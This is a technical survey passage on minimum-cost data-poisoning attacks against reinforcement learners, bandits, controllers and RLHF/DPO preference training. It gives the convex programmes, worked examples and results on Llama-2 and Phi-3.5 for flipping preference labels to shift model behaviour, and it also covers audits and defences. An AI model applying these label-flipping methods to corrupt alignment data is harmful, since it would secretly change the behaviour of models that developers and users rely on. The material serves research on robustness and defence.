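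The learner then computes q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with each later reward discounted by a further factor γ < 1. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s, a) max_{a′} q(s′, a′).

The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy π†, which specifies one action for every state. They change only the rewards, so P̂ stays fixed and the maximum is the only nonlinear part. But the attacker already knows which action must achieve the maximum, since π†(s′) has to be the best action in state s′. They can therefore replace the Bellman equation with

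q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s, a) q(s′, π†(s′)),

and add the condition

q(s, π†(s)) ≥ q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a.

Both sets of constraints are linear in the values q and the altered rewards, so minimising the sum of squared changes is a quadratic programme. For any given rewards, the equations for q have a unique solution, which is affine in Δ. If the attacker could alter the recorded next states, P̂ would also be unknown, and the products of P̂ and q would make the problem bilinear.

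A small example from the paper has two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and γ = 0.9. The log contains one record for each state–action pair. Always staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The attacker wants the learner to move in every state, with a margin of ε = 1. The smallest perturbation swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. Always moving is then worth 10, while staying once and then moving is worth 9. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, which gives a norm of 2.

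The attacker can impose any target policy if every state–action pair appears in the log. One way is to set the reward to (1 − γ)ε for each target action and −γε for every other action. Every target action then has a value of ε and every other action a value of 0, whatever the transitions are. This attack may be far from the smallest.

Ma, Sun and colleagues also bound the size of the smallest perturbation from the unaltered log. Let D be the largest amount by which a target action's value falls short of what it needs, including the margin, let n be the number of records and let m_min be the number for the least-sampled state–action pair. Then

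½(1 − γ)D√m_min ≤ ‖Δ‖ ≤ ½(1 + γ)D√n.

An attacker or an engineer can compute both bounds before solving the programme, but the bounds can be very far apart. In the two-state example, D is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. As γ approaches 1, the lower bound shrinks to zero and gives almost no information about robustness.

In a larger test, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal. Entering an ordinary cell earned −1, entering a hazardous cell −10 and reaching the goal 2. The original policy avoided the hazardous cells, and the attacker wanted the agent to take a shorter route through them. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation had a norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In another grid, the attacker diverted the agent from a nearby goal worth 1 to a more distant one worth 2. The perturbation had a norm of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards.

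Much of the total change in the first grid was to a single odd record. The learner's model lets the agent stay at the goal forever and keep choosing actions there, all with a reward of 0. The target policy specified "up" at the goal, so "up" had to become better than the other actions. The attack raised the reward for "up" by 2.139, which the agent could collect again at every later step. This made arriving early more valuable, and so made the hazardous short cut more attractive. When the attacker minimised the sum of absolute changes, the attack only raised this one reward, by 3.27. A learner that ended the episode at the goal would not have this weakness, so the figures for this grid may not apply to other systems.

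In the second grid, minimising the sum of absolute changes altered the rewards of 12 of the 124 state–action pairs, with a total change of 1.05.

Learners that estimate q with a neural network don't have linear equations of this kind, so attackers must use approximate methods. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests several on a simulated walking robot trained with the CQL algorithm. The robot scored 3,718 without an attack. In one setting, random noise reduced the score to 3,152, concentrating the changes on the records where the learner's predictions were worst reduced it to 929, and the paper's own method of spreading the changes reduced it to 681. In the other setting, concentrating the changes did more damage than the paper's method, reducing the score to 859 rather than 924, although the paper describes its method as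 consistently the most damaging.

### Linear-quadratic control

Ma, Sun and colleagues also attack a linear-quadratic regulator, the type of controller that King and colleagues later attacked through its stored states. In the same notation, the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, and the reward is minus a loss made up of the quadratic terms given by Q and R, a linear term in the state, and a constant. The learner estimates A and B from the recorded states and fits the loss to the rewards by least squares. The loss is linear in its coefficients, so this is also a linear-reward learner, with features that include squares and products of the state variables.

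The learner then computes the best rule, which has the form u = Kx + k. The usual formula for K contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on R and on another unknown matrix P, which describes the lowest future loss. This looks far from linear, but the attacker already knows the rule they want, K† and k†. Multiplying out the inverse gives

(R + γBᵀPB)K† = −γBᵀPA and P = γAᵀP(A + BK†) + Q.

These equations are linear in P, Q and R because A, B and K† are fixed. Two similar equations involve k†. By contrast, King and colleagues' attack altered the states, which made A unknown and led to products of unknown matrices.

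The remaining difficulty is that the learner fits the loss under restrictions. Q must have no negative eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of R must stay above a small positive floor, so that the control problem has a sensible solution. These restrictions make the fit a nonlinear function of the rewards. Suppose the learner estimates a single coefficient that can't be negative, and the unrestricted estimate b is linear in the rewards. The learner's fit is b if b is positive and 0 otherwise. The pairs (b, fit) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are both possible, but their midpoint (0, ½) is not, so the constraint linking the fit to the rewards is not convex.

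Ma, Sun and colleagues replace this problem with a stricter one, in which the attacker must choose rewards whose unrestricted fit already satisfies the eigenvalue conditions. The learner's restrictions then don't change the fit. The new problem is convex because the unrestricted fit satisfies linear equations and the matrices that meet the eigenvalue conditions form a convex set.

Any solution to the stricter problem is a valid attack on the learner, but a smaller attack may exist. In the one-coefficient example, an attacker who wants a fit of 0 would have to make b exactly 0, even though any negative value would also work. The stricter problem has a solution whenever the target rule is optimal for some loss that meets the eigenvalue conditions, because the attacker could replace every reward with minus that loss. An arbitrary K† and k† may not be optimal for any such loss, so this attacker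 has less freedom than the one who attacks the grid.

The test used a simulated vehicle with a position and a velocity in two dimensions. The learner used 400 records from a random controller, and its original rule drove the vehicle to the origin. The attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1) instead. After the attack, K and k matched the target to the two or three digits printed. The perturbation had a norm of 0.73, about 0.6% of the original rewards' norm of 112.94. When the attacker minimised the sum of absolute changes, only 10 of the 400 rewards changed.

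The target rule was fairly easy to reach because the attacker derived it from the true loss and moved only the destination. K therefore hardly changed, and nearly all the difference was in the constant k, which went from almost zero to (−0.01, 1.35). The experiment doesn't show how much the data would have to change to make the vehicle steer in a completely different way.

### Bonuses that depend on the spread of rewards

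Some UCB algorithms estimate the noise from the data, so an arm with erratic rewards gets a larger bonus than one with steady rewards. The empirical variance of an arm's rewards is quadratic in those rewards, and the standard deviation is its square root. Both are convex in Δ but not affine.

As with altered contexts, a convex bonus is easy to handle for the rivals but difficult for the target. If the bonus is a multiple of the standard deviation and the attacker edits only the rivals' rewards, the search is a second-order cone programme.

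Suppose the target has two records, both with a reward of 0.5. Its score is the average reward plus twice the standard deviation, and it needs a score of 1 to win. The attacker can change the rewards to 0.8 and 0.4, or to 0.4 and 0.8. Either attack raises the average to 0.6 and the standard deviation from zero to 0.2, which gives a score of 1. Both have the smallest possible norm, about 0.316. Halfway between them, both rewards are 0.6, the standard deviation is zero and the score is only 0.6. The set of successful changes is therefore not convex, and the smallest perturbation is no longer unique.

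Thompson sampling has the same difficulty if the learner doesn't know the variance. Honda and Takemura (2013) study this case for normal rewards in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*. The posterior for an arm's mean is then wider when its recorded rewards vary more, so the spread d_a in the union bound would change with Δ.

The attacker can restore convexity by changing all the rewards of an arm by the same amount, which leaves the arm's variance unchanged. For the UCB rule, this gives a quadratic programme that always has a solution, but the perturbation it finds can be much larger than necessary. In the two-record example, both rewards would have to rise by 0.5, giving a perturbation of norm 0.707. Using this norm to measure the learner's robustness would overestimate it by a factor of more than two.

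## What if the learner fits its rewards to preference labels?

Developers of language models rarely have numerical rewards to train on, so they show annotators a prompt and two possible outputs and ask them to mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these labels to score outputs, and the developers train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. An attacker who flips some of the labels can change the reward model. Finding the smallest set of flips that misleads the learner is close to a convex programme, although the reward model's fit has no closed-form solution.

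### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which annotators prefer the first output to the second with probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}), where t is the first output's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss.

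Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study a common kind of reward model. The developer replaces the last layer of a trained language model. The remaining layers form an embedding φ that turns a prompt and an output into d numbers, and the new layer computes the reward as rᵀφ. If training changes only r, the reward is linear in known features, so this is a linear-reward learner trained on labels instead of rewards. The attacker is an annotator who can change labels but not prompts or outputs.

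### Labels that produce the same model

For comparison i, let φ_i be the features of the first output minus those of the second, and let θ_i be the share of annotators who preferred the first. (Here θ is a list of label shares, not a coefficient vector.) The loss is

−Σ_i [θ_i log σ(rᵀφ_i) + (1 − θ_i) log σ(−rᵀφ_i)].

No formula gives the best r, but the gradient is simple. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), so the gradient with respect to r is

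−Σ_i φ_i(θ_i − σ(rᵀφ_i)).

The loss is convex, so r is a best fit exactly when this gradient is zero. If Φ is the matrix with the φ_i as its columns, the condition is

Φθ = Φσ(Φᵀr),

where σ applies to each entry separately. The labels appear only on the left, and only through Φθ, a list of d numbers. Two labellings with the same Φθ therefore give the same reward model, however many individual labels differ. The converse also holds, because a given r fixes the right side.

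This assumes that a best fit exists and is unique. The fit is unique if the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space, which Kusaka and colleagues checked for the language models they used. A best fit may not exist if some r predicts every label correctly, because scaling up that r keeps lowering the loss. A ridge penalty would solve both problems. It adds a multiple of r to the right side of the condition, so the labels still affect the fit only through Φθ.

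Ridge regression on rewards has the same property, since its estimate depends on arm a's rewards only through the d numbers in X_aᵀy_a. The coefficients are a linear function of those numbers in ridge regression, but a nonlinear function here.

Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words. In three comparisons the first output is longer by 100, 200 and 300 words, so Φ = (1, 2, 3). Annotators preferred the shorter output in the first comparison and the longer one in the other two, so the labels are θ = (0, 1, 1) and Φθ = 5. Solving the condition numerically gives r ≈ 0.73, which means the reward model favours longer outputs.

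An attacker who flips the first and third labels gets (1, 1, 0). Now Φθ = 3 and r = 0, so length no longer matters. Flipping only the second label gives (0, 0, 1), for which Φθ is also 3, so one flip produces the same reward model as two.

### The cheapest labelling

Suppose the attacker already has an attack that works, perhaps a wasteful one. Let θ_O be the original labels, δ the changes that this attack makes and ζ the changes in a cheaper version. The search is then

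minimise ‖ζ‖

subject to Φζ = Φδ and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1 in every entry.

This is a convex programme. It is linear if the objective is the sum of absolute label changes, which equals the number of flipped labels when each comparison has one label. The existing attack satisfies the constraints, so the solution's objective value can't be higher than that attack's. Kusaka and colleagues use the programme to shrink attacks that other methods produce.

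In the length example, the linear programme changes only the third label, because changing that label moves Φθ most. It lowers θ_3 from 1 to 1/3, which is two-thirds of a flip. With three annotators per comparison, this requires flipping two of the nine labels, while the attack on the second comparison would require three flips.

An attacker who targets a bandit needs to change only one decision, but this attacker specifies the whole reward model, which makes the constraints linear. If the attacker only wanted one output to outscore another by some margin, the usual argument would require the scores to be affine in the labels, and they aren't.

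Suppose a model has two features, and separate comparisons determine each coefficient, so that a label share of θ gives a coefficient of log(θ/(1 − θ)). The attacker wants the two coefficients to add up to at least 2.19. Label shares of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) both give 2.20, but their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), gives only 1.69, so the set of successful labellings is not convex.

Many reward models can usually produce the behaviour an attacker wants. The smallest data change that makes the learner fit a particular one is therefore an upper bound on the change needed to produce the behaviour, and the true minimum may be much smaller.

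### Why extra comparisons make an attack cheaper

The constraint Φζ = Φδ consists of d equations in N unknowns, where N is the number of comparisons. When N is much larger than d, the attacker has many ways to satisfy it.

The row space of Φ is the set of all lists of N numbers of the form Φᵀv. A change to the labels at right angles to this space doesn't change Φθ, so it doesn't affect the learner. If P is the orthogonal projection onto the row space, every permitted ζ has the same projection as the original attack, Pζ = Pδ. When size is measured by the Euclidean norm and the limits on the labels aren't binding, the smallest change is Pδ, by the same use of Pythagoras's theorem as for a single bandit arm.

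For the number of flips, a lower bound follows in two steps. Since Pζ = Pδ, multiplying ζ entry by entry with Pδ and adding up gives ‖Pδ‖₂². The same sum is at most the total absolute change in ζ times the largest absolute entry of Pδ. So

number of flips ≥ ‖Pδ‖₂² / ‖Pδ‖_∞.

In the length example, δ is (1, 0, −1) and Pδ is (−1/7, −2/7, −3/7). The bound is (2/7)/(3/7), or 2/3, the same as the linear programme's result.

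The upper bound is less useful. Pδ satisfies the equations at a cost of 6/7, but it would take the first label share from 0 to −1/7. Kusaka and colleagues therefore mix Pδ with δ until every share is between 0 and 1. The permitted mixture depends on how far the original attack's label shares stay from 0 and 1. If even one comparison in that attack has unanimous labels, this distance is zero and the bound does not improve on the original attack, unless Pδ was already within the limits. Labels are always unanimous when each comparison has one annotator, so the formal guarantee often adds nothing in the most common case. In their simulations, however, the cost of Pδ was a good upper limit whenever it was below the cost of the original attack. It was about three to four times the lower bound.

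A rough calculation shows when savings begin. If an attack flips k labels at random, δ has length √k, and projecting it onto d of N dimensions leaves a length of about √(kd/N). If the projection's N entries follow a bell curve, their absolute values sum to about 0.8√(kd), which is less than k when k exceeds 0.64d. When the attack flips 10% of the labels, savings therefore begin at about 6.4 comparisons per feature. Kusaka and colleagues found savings from about five comparisons per feature in simulations with random features and 10% of labels flipped.

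Imposing a given reward model takes a larger change to the data when the learner uses more features. If the row space of one embedding contains that of another, and both can represent the target model, the smallest attack on the richer embedding is at least as large, because it has to satisfy all the equations of the poorer one and perhaps others.

### Tests on language models

Kusaka and colleagues started from RLHFPoison, an existing attack that makes a language model write longer outputs, and used it to flip 5% of the labels. This came to about 3,700 of the 73,907 comparisons in the PKU-SafeRLHF data set and 8,040 of the 160,800 in HH-RLHF. They then solved the linear programme, rounded the result and trained three language models on the labels.

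The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an output's log-probability since the start of training as that output's reward. The theory requires a fixed embedding, but here the embedding was not fixed because DPO trained the whole network. The length figures below are average increases relative to the outputs of a model trained on the original labels.

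| Data set and model | Features | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
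| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise with the number of comparisons per feature in all six cases. There were no savings in a third data set, which had about 3,060 training comparisons, slightly fewer than the 3,072 features of the smallest model. With fewer comparisons than features, the equations generally have only one solution, the original attack.

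The attack with fewer flips may not work as well. On HH-RLHF, it used 30% fewer flips but had only half the effect on Phi-3.5-mini. The effect on the two Llama models was also smaller, though those figures are very uncertain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b wrote even longer outputs after the attack with fewer flips. The two columns differ, so the two labellings did not produce the same model. The paper doesn't compare these results with RLHFPoison run at a lower flip rate, so it's hard to tell how much of the reduction in flips is due to the programme and how much RLHFPoison could have achieved by simply flipping fewer labels.

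### Whole labels and trained embeddings

Part of the gap between theory and practice comes from rounding. The programme treats each label share as continuous, but m annotators can only produce shares that are multiples of 1/m. In the length example with one annotator, the share of 1/3 rounds to 0. The labels become (0, 1, 0), and r is about −0.30 instead of 0, so the reward model penalises length.

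With one label per comparison, a linear programme of this kind has an optimal solution with at most d labels strictly between 0 and 1, so rounding matters less as N grows relative to d. In the simulations, even with a single annotator, the smaller attack's predicted preferences differed from the original attack's by about a tenth of the shift the original attack caused, provided N was large enough. But for Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, up to 3,072 labels could need rounding, and the final attack flipped only about 5,600.

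Kusaka and colleagues also assume that the learner minimises its expected loss over random labels, rather than its loss on the recorded labels. This is harmless if the attacker edits a finished data set, because the derivation is exact when θ is the recorded share of labels. But an annotator who works before the others have finished can only guess the others' labels, so Φθ will miss its target by a random amount. The programme also lets the attacker flip any label in the data set, while a real annotator sees only part of it.

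The attacker must also know the embedding. If training also changes the embedding, many combinations of embedding and output layer may fit the labels equally well, so the labels alone don't determine which one the learner ends up with. In that case, Kusaka and colleagues require only that the target model be among the best fits. Solving the original programme with the target model's embedding gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest data change that achieves this weaker goal.

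In the worst case for the developer, the embedding is flexible enough to shrink to a single useful feature, the target model's reward. The d equations become one, which weights each label change by the difference in reward that the target model assigns to the two outputs. The attacker would flip the comparisons where that difference is largest. This gives a lower bound on the size of the label changes needed for any embedding, but Kusaka and colleagues warn that it may be too pessimistic, because training may well produce a different model that fits the same labels. In their tests on language models, they treated the embedding from before training as fixed.

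### Choosing whole flips

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) keep the labels as whole numbers from the start. They study DPO for a log-linear policy, which picks each output with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. When the loss compares two outputs, the normalising constants cancel, leaving logistic regression on the feature differences φ_i, with a ridge penalty.

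Flipping label i shifts the gradient of the loss by

v_i = o_iβφ_i,

where o_i is 1 if annotators preferred the first output and −1 otherwise, and β is a constant in the DPO loss. The shift doesn't depend on the current coefficients. To make the learner adopt a target policy, the attacker needs the gradient of the altered loss to be zero there. If g† is the gradient of the original loss at the target, the problem is to find the smallest set of flips whose vectors v_i add up to −g†. This is the condition Φζ = Φδ again, except that each label must flip completely or stay as it is.

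With a single feature, choosing which labels to flip is a version of the subset-sum problem. In the length example with β = 1 and no penalty, the available shifts are −1, 2 and 3 (the first is negative because that label was 0), and the attacker needs a total of 2. Flipping the second label alone gives this total, and so does flipping the first and third together. With many labels and features, the problem is NP-hard and may have no exact solution. Yang and colleagues assume that one exists, or accept a small error ε in the gradient. With that error, the learned coefficients are within ε/m of the target, where m measures the curvature of the loss. They also assume that the attacker knows the features.

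The paper proposes two methods. The first lets each label flip any whole number of times and adds a penalty for large numbers. It then searches for a good combination of flips with standard algorithms for lattices (regular grids of points). A strong penalty rules out flipping a label twice, but it can also make the method choose too few flips. In both tests for which the paper gives figures, the penalty that guarantees no label flips twice was more than double the highest penalty that guarantees the right number of flips. With small penalties, the method still recovered the planted flips almost perfectly.

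The second method is greedy. At each step it picks the label whose vector lines up best with what remains of the target, then subtracts that vector. It provably finds the right flips if there are few of them and their vectors point in sufficiently different directions. In one simulation the guarantee covered only three flips, but the method still worked fairly well with more. The method ignores the sign of the alignment, so outside the guaranteed cases it can pick a flip that increases the error.

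In each test, Yang and colleagues chose some flips at random, computed the resulting gradient shift and checked whether the methods could recover the flips from it. For the Stanford Human Preferences data set, they used 768 features. The lattice method had to find 7 flips among 50 comparisons, and the greedy method had to find 10 among 401. In a test of both methods on the same 50 comparisons, each found all 7 flips, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in 0.00014 seconds.

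These tests are easier than they look because all of them had at least as many features as comparisons, so the vectors v_i were almost certainly linearly independent. The equations then have only one solution, even if fractional flips are allowed, and an ordinary linear solver would have found the planted flips. Real preference data sets tend to have far more comparisons than features. Choosing between flips becomes hard in that setting, which is also where Kusaka and colleagues found savings.

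The attack changed the learned policy, which ended up about 0.224 away from the policy trained on clean labels and 0.012 away from the target policy. But the distance from the target was almost the same in other runs where the lattice method picked the wrong flips, so this small distance isn't strong evidence that finding the right flips matters.

Yang and colleagues show that each flipped label also shifts the gradient of a linear reward model by a fixed amount, although the effect on the final language model depends on how the developers then train it. For a neural network trained by DPO, the shift from each flip is still known but changes as the network learns, so cancelling the gradient at the target no longer guarantees that training will end there.

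### What an audit of the labels can use

Different labellings can produce the same reward model, so inspecting the model can't reveal which labels someone flipped. In the length example, an auditor who found r = 0 would have to look at the annotations to tell whether to suspect the second label or the other two.

The linear programme can still show how exposed a data set is. An auditor can specify a harmful reward model and compute the minimum number of flips, counting fractional ones, that would produce exactly that model. No real attack can do so with fewer. Yang and colleagues give lower bounds that are quicker to compute, such as the length of g† divided by 2β when no feature vector is longer than 1. For an exact attack, the linear programme's bound is at least as strong as theirs, because their proofs also hold for fractional flips. To test how much harm a single annotator could do,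 the auditor can require ζ_i = 0 for every label that someone else supplied, which keeps the programme linear.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the length of v_i to measure how much damage a flip could do. Flipping a label reverses v_i without changing its length, so a defender can compute the score without knowing which labels are honest. The defender could also use the score to decide which annotations to recheck first.

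In a stress test on 160,000 comparisons, the attacker flipped 30% of the labels. When the flips fell on the highest-scoring comparisons, removing those comparisons reduced the divergence between the learned policy and one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. Against the greedy targeted attack, removal combined with a ridge penalty gave a divergence of 0.118, only slightly better than the 0.130 from the penalty alone. A targeted attacker chooses flips by the direction of v_i as well as its length, so many of the flips will not be among the highest-scoring comparisons.

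Other methods estimate from the labels which ones to trust. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a model of annotator error and proves that, with enough data, it recovers the same parameters as clean labels would. The proof assumes that the flips follow this error model, which need not hold when an attacker picks them for their effect on Φθ. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 for how reliable it seems. Reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the fit unchanged, so the data alone can't distinguish honest labels from reversed ones. To choose between the two, the method adds a penalty for each comparison with a low weight, which favours the fit that agrees with most of the labels.

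## When can no affordable perturbation succeed?

If an attacker edits a stored log, the quadratic programme may have no solution because the learner's estimates for the relevant arms don't depend on the rewards. An attacker who alters rewards as the learner runs may have to do so in nearly every round, so the total change grows linearly with the number of rounds. Whether an attack fails depends mainly on the directions of the feature vectors.

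### Arms that no reward change can move

An offline attacker can't move an arm with w_a = 0, which means that its influence vector is zero. A second form of that vector shows when this happens. Since X_a(X_aᵀX_a + λI) = (X_aX_aᵀ + λI)X_a,

p_a = X_aV_a⁻¹x* = (X_aX_aᵀ + λI)⁻¹X_ax*.

The matrix in front of X_ax* is invertible, so p_a is zero exactly when X_ax* is zero, which means that every context in which the learner picked arm a is orthogonal to the target context x*. The arm's predicted reward at x* is then zero whatever rewards the log contains, and since V_ax* = λx*, its upper confidence bound there is just the bonus, α_a‖x*‖/√λ.

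If the target arm isn't stuck, the attacker can raise its rewards until it beats every rival. If it is stuck, they can still lower every rival that isn't. The attack fails only if the target and some rival a are both stuck and the target's bonus is too small to win by the margin:

α_{a*}‖x*‖/√λ < ε + α_a‖x*‖/√λ.

This is the feasibility theorem of Ma and colleagues, who state the condition with the general form of the bonus, but the simpler form shows how the result depends on the algorithm. LinUCB uses the same α for every arm, so the two bonuses are equal and any stuck rival prevents a stuck target from winning. OFUL's α_a grows with the data on arm a, so a stuck target with more data than its stuck rival can still win if the target's context vector is long enough.

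### A three-dimensional example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four arms, each of which has a single past context:

X₁ = [1, 0, 0], X₂ = [0, −1, 1], X₃ = [0, 2, 0], X₄ = [2, 0, 0].

The learner is OFUL with σ = S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1, and the attacker wants arm 4. Arm 4 is stuck in every context of the form (0, y, z), so only these contexts can be out of reach. OFUL's formula gives α₄ = 3.757, and each rival blocks a different set of contexts:

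| Rival | α_a | Contexts in which the rival and arm 4 are both stuck | Contexts the rival blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 3.585 | (0, y, z) | Those shorter than 5.83 |
| Arm 2 | 3.663 | (0, y, y) | Those shorter than 10.6 |
| Arm 3 | 3.757 | (0, 0, z) | All of them |

Arm 1 therefore blocks a disc, arm 2 a line segment and arm 3 a whole line. The disc and the segment are this large only because the margin is large. With the margin of 0.001 used in the other experiments, the disc's radius would be 0.006. Arm 3's line would remain, because arms 3 and 4 have equal bonuses on that line and no reward change can break the tie.

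More data usually makes more contexts attackable. An arm is stuck only for contexts at right angles to every context in its records, so a new record can shrink this set but never enlarge it. In the example, a second record for arm 1 with context (0, 0, 0.5) reduces the disc to a segment along the y-axis. If arm 4 then gets a record with context (0, 1, 0), arms 1 and 2 block only the origin, where every score is zero, and arm 3 blocks only a segment of its line.

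There are exceptions, because new data also change the bonuses. The extra record for arm 1 raises its α to 3.628, closer to arm 4's, so arm 1 now blocks contexts on the y-axis up to a length of 7.77. One of these, (0, 7, 0), was attackable before the record was added.

Once the target arm has as many linearly independent contexts as there are features, changing its data can move its estimated reward at every context except the origin. In Yahoo's data, a single recorded visit is enough to make an article's estimated reward movable for every reader, because each reader's six features include a constant 1 and none is negative, so no two readers' vectors are orthogonal. More data make the smallest successful perturbation larger, but they don't make the attack impossible.

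### Attacks that are possible but too large

The theorem establishes whether an attack is possible, but the required change in rewards grows gradually as the target context approaches the boundary where attacks become impossible. Suppose an article's only record has the context (1, 0), and λ = 1. In the target context (0.01, 1), that record has an influence of 0.005, so raising the prediction by 1 requires changing the reward by 200. This is feasible under the theorem, which allows rewards of any size.

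If every reward must stay between 0 and 1, each arm has a highest and a lowest upper confidence bound that the attacker can give it. The arms share no records, so with one target context the attack is possible exactly when the target's highest bound exceeds every rival's lowest bound by at least ε. In the two-article example with LinUCB, erasing both clicks on article A leaves its bound at 1.055, which consists entirely of the bonus. Article B could exceed this with its 24 records. If B had 2,000 records, its bound would be only 1.052 even if all of them were clicks, so the attack would fail. With bounded rewards, extra data on the target can therefore make the attack impossible.

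### A learner that keeps learning

An offline attacker changes the data once and controls the learner until the next refit, whereas an online attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before it reaches the learner. The online attacker wants the learner to pick the target in all but a vanishing share of T rounds. An attack is affordable if the sum of its absolute changes is sublinear in T, meaning that the average absolute change per round goes to zero as T grows.

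Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study this problem for bandits without contexts, where the arms are unrelated. Suppose the attacker knows every arm's expected reward. Whenever the learner picks a rival, the attacker lowers the reward by just enough to put the rival's expected reward ε below the target's, and leaves the target's own rewards unchanged. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. If the learner's regret grows like log T, it picks the rivals only about log T times, and the attacker changes rewards only in those rounds.

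Raising the target's rewards instead would make the total perturbation grow linearly with the number of rounds, because a successful attack makes the learner pick the target in nearly every round. The offline programme, by contrast, usually divides the perturbation between raising the target's rewards and lowering those of its rivals.

The attacker doesn't need to know the expected rewards. Jun and colleagues use a confidence width for an average of N rewards,

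β(N) = √((2σ²/N) log(π²KN²/(3δ))),

which holds for all arms and all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Against an ε-greedy learner, the attacker keeps each rival's altered average at least 2β(N) below the target's, where N is the target's number of records. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this buffer is about 0.28 after ten records of the target and 0.04 after a thousand. The learner then picks the target whenever it isn't exploring. If its exploration rate falls like 1/t, the total cost is of order log T.

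Attacks on UCB learners need an additional buffer Δ₀, because a rival's bonus can draw the learner back to that rival. The learner returns only if the bonus, 3σ√(log t/N), is larger than Δ₀, which limits the number of returns to about 9σ² log t/Δ₀². A larger buffer requires a larger change at each intervention but fewer interventions. For a million rounds, one rival whose expected reward is 0.5 above the target's, and the same σ and δ, the theorem with Δ₀ = σ allows at most 126 picks of the rival and bounds the total change at about 100. An attacker who knows T in advance can choose Δ₀ = σ√(log T), which allows at most 11 picks and lowers the bound to about 15. Raising the target's reward by 0.5 in every round would require a total change of 500,000.

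This approach always works if the attacker can lower rewards without limit. But if rewards are clicks recorded as 0 or 1, the attacker can't lower a rival article's rewards below those of an article that nobody clicks. Adding fake records to the starting log could help. Garcelon and colleagues showed that contextual learners that fit separate coefficients for each arm are vulnerable to similar attacks, because changing one arm's rewards doesn't affect the estimates for the others.

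### Arms that share one parameter

In a linear stochastic bandit, each arm a has a fixed feature vector x_a and an expected reward x_aᵀθ, where θ is unknown and shared by all arms. The learner fits one θ to all the data, so changing one arm's reward can alter the estimates for every arm. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) show in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that, because of this dependence, no attack can achieve some targets if its total change to the rewards grows sublinearly with the number of rounds.

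One example has three arms, x₁ = (0, 1), x₂ = (1, 2) and x₃ = (−1, 2), with θ = (1, 1), so the expected rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to choose arm 1. Without arm 3, the attacker could alter arm 2's rewards as if θ were (−2, 1), which would leave arm 1 worth 1 and make arm 2 worth 0. But with arm 3 present, x₂ + x₃ = 4x₁, so the expected rewards of arms 2 and 3 must add up to four times that of arm 1. As long as arm 1 is worth 1, arm 2 or arm 3 must be worth at least 2, so the attacker can't make arm 1 look best.

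Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a convex programme. Let x̃ be the target's feature vector. The attacker looks for a false parameter θ′ that solves

maximise ε over ε and θ′

subject to x̃ᵀθ′ ≥ ε + x_aᵀθ′ for every rival a,

x̃ᵀθ′ = x̃ᵀθ and ‖θ′‖ ≤ 1.

The equality keeps the target's expected reward at its true value, so θ′ can differ from θ only in directions perpendicular to x̃. The norm limit keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the real ones. The optimal value is the attackability gap, ε*.

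Suppose θ = (0.6, 0.7), which has length 0.92, and the target is (0.5, 0), which has a reward of 0.3. The equality constraint fixes the first coefficient of θ′ at 0.6, and the norm limit allows the second to be any v from −0.8 to 0.8.

- If the only rival is (0, 1), its false reward is v. The attacker sets v = −0.8, and the gap is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The learner would otherwise prefer this rival, whose true reward is 0.7.
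- If the only rival is (1, 0), its false reward is 0.6 for every v. The gap is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the attacker can't force the target at sublinear cost.

If both rivals are present, the gap is still −0.3, because the target has to beat every rival at once.

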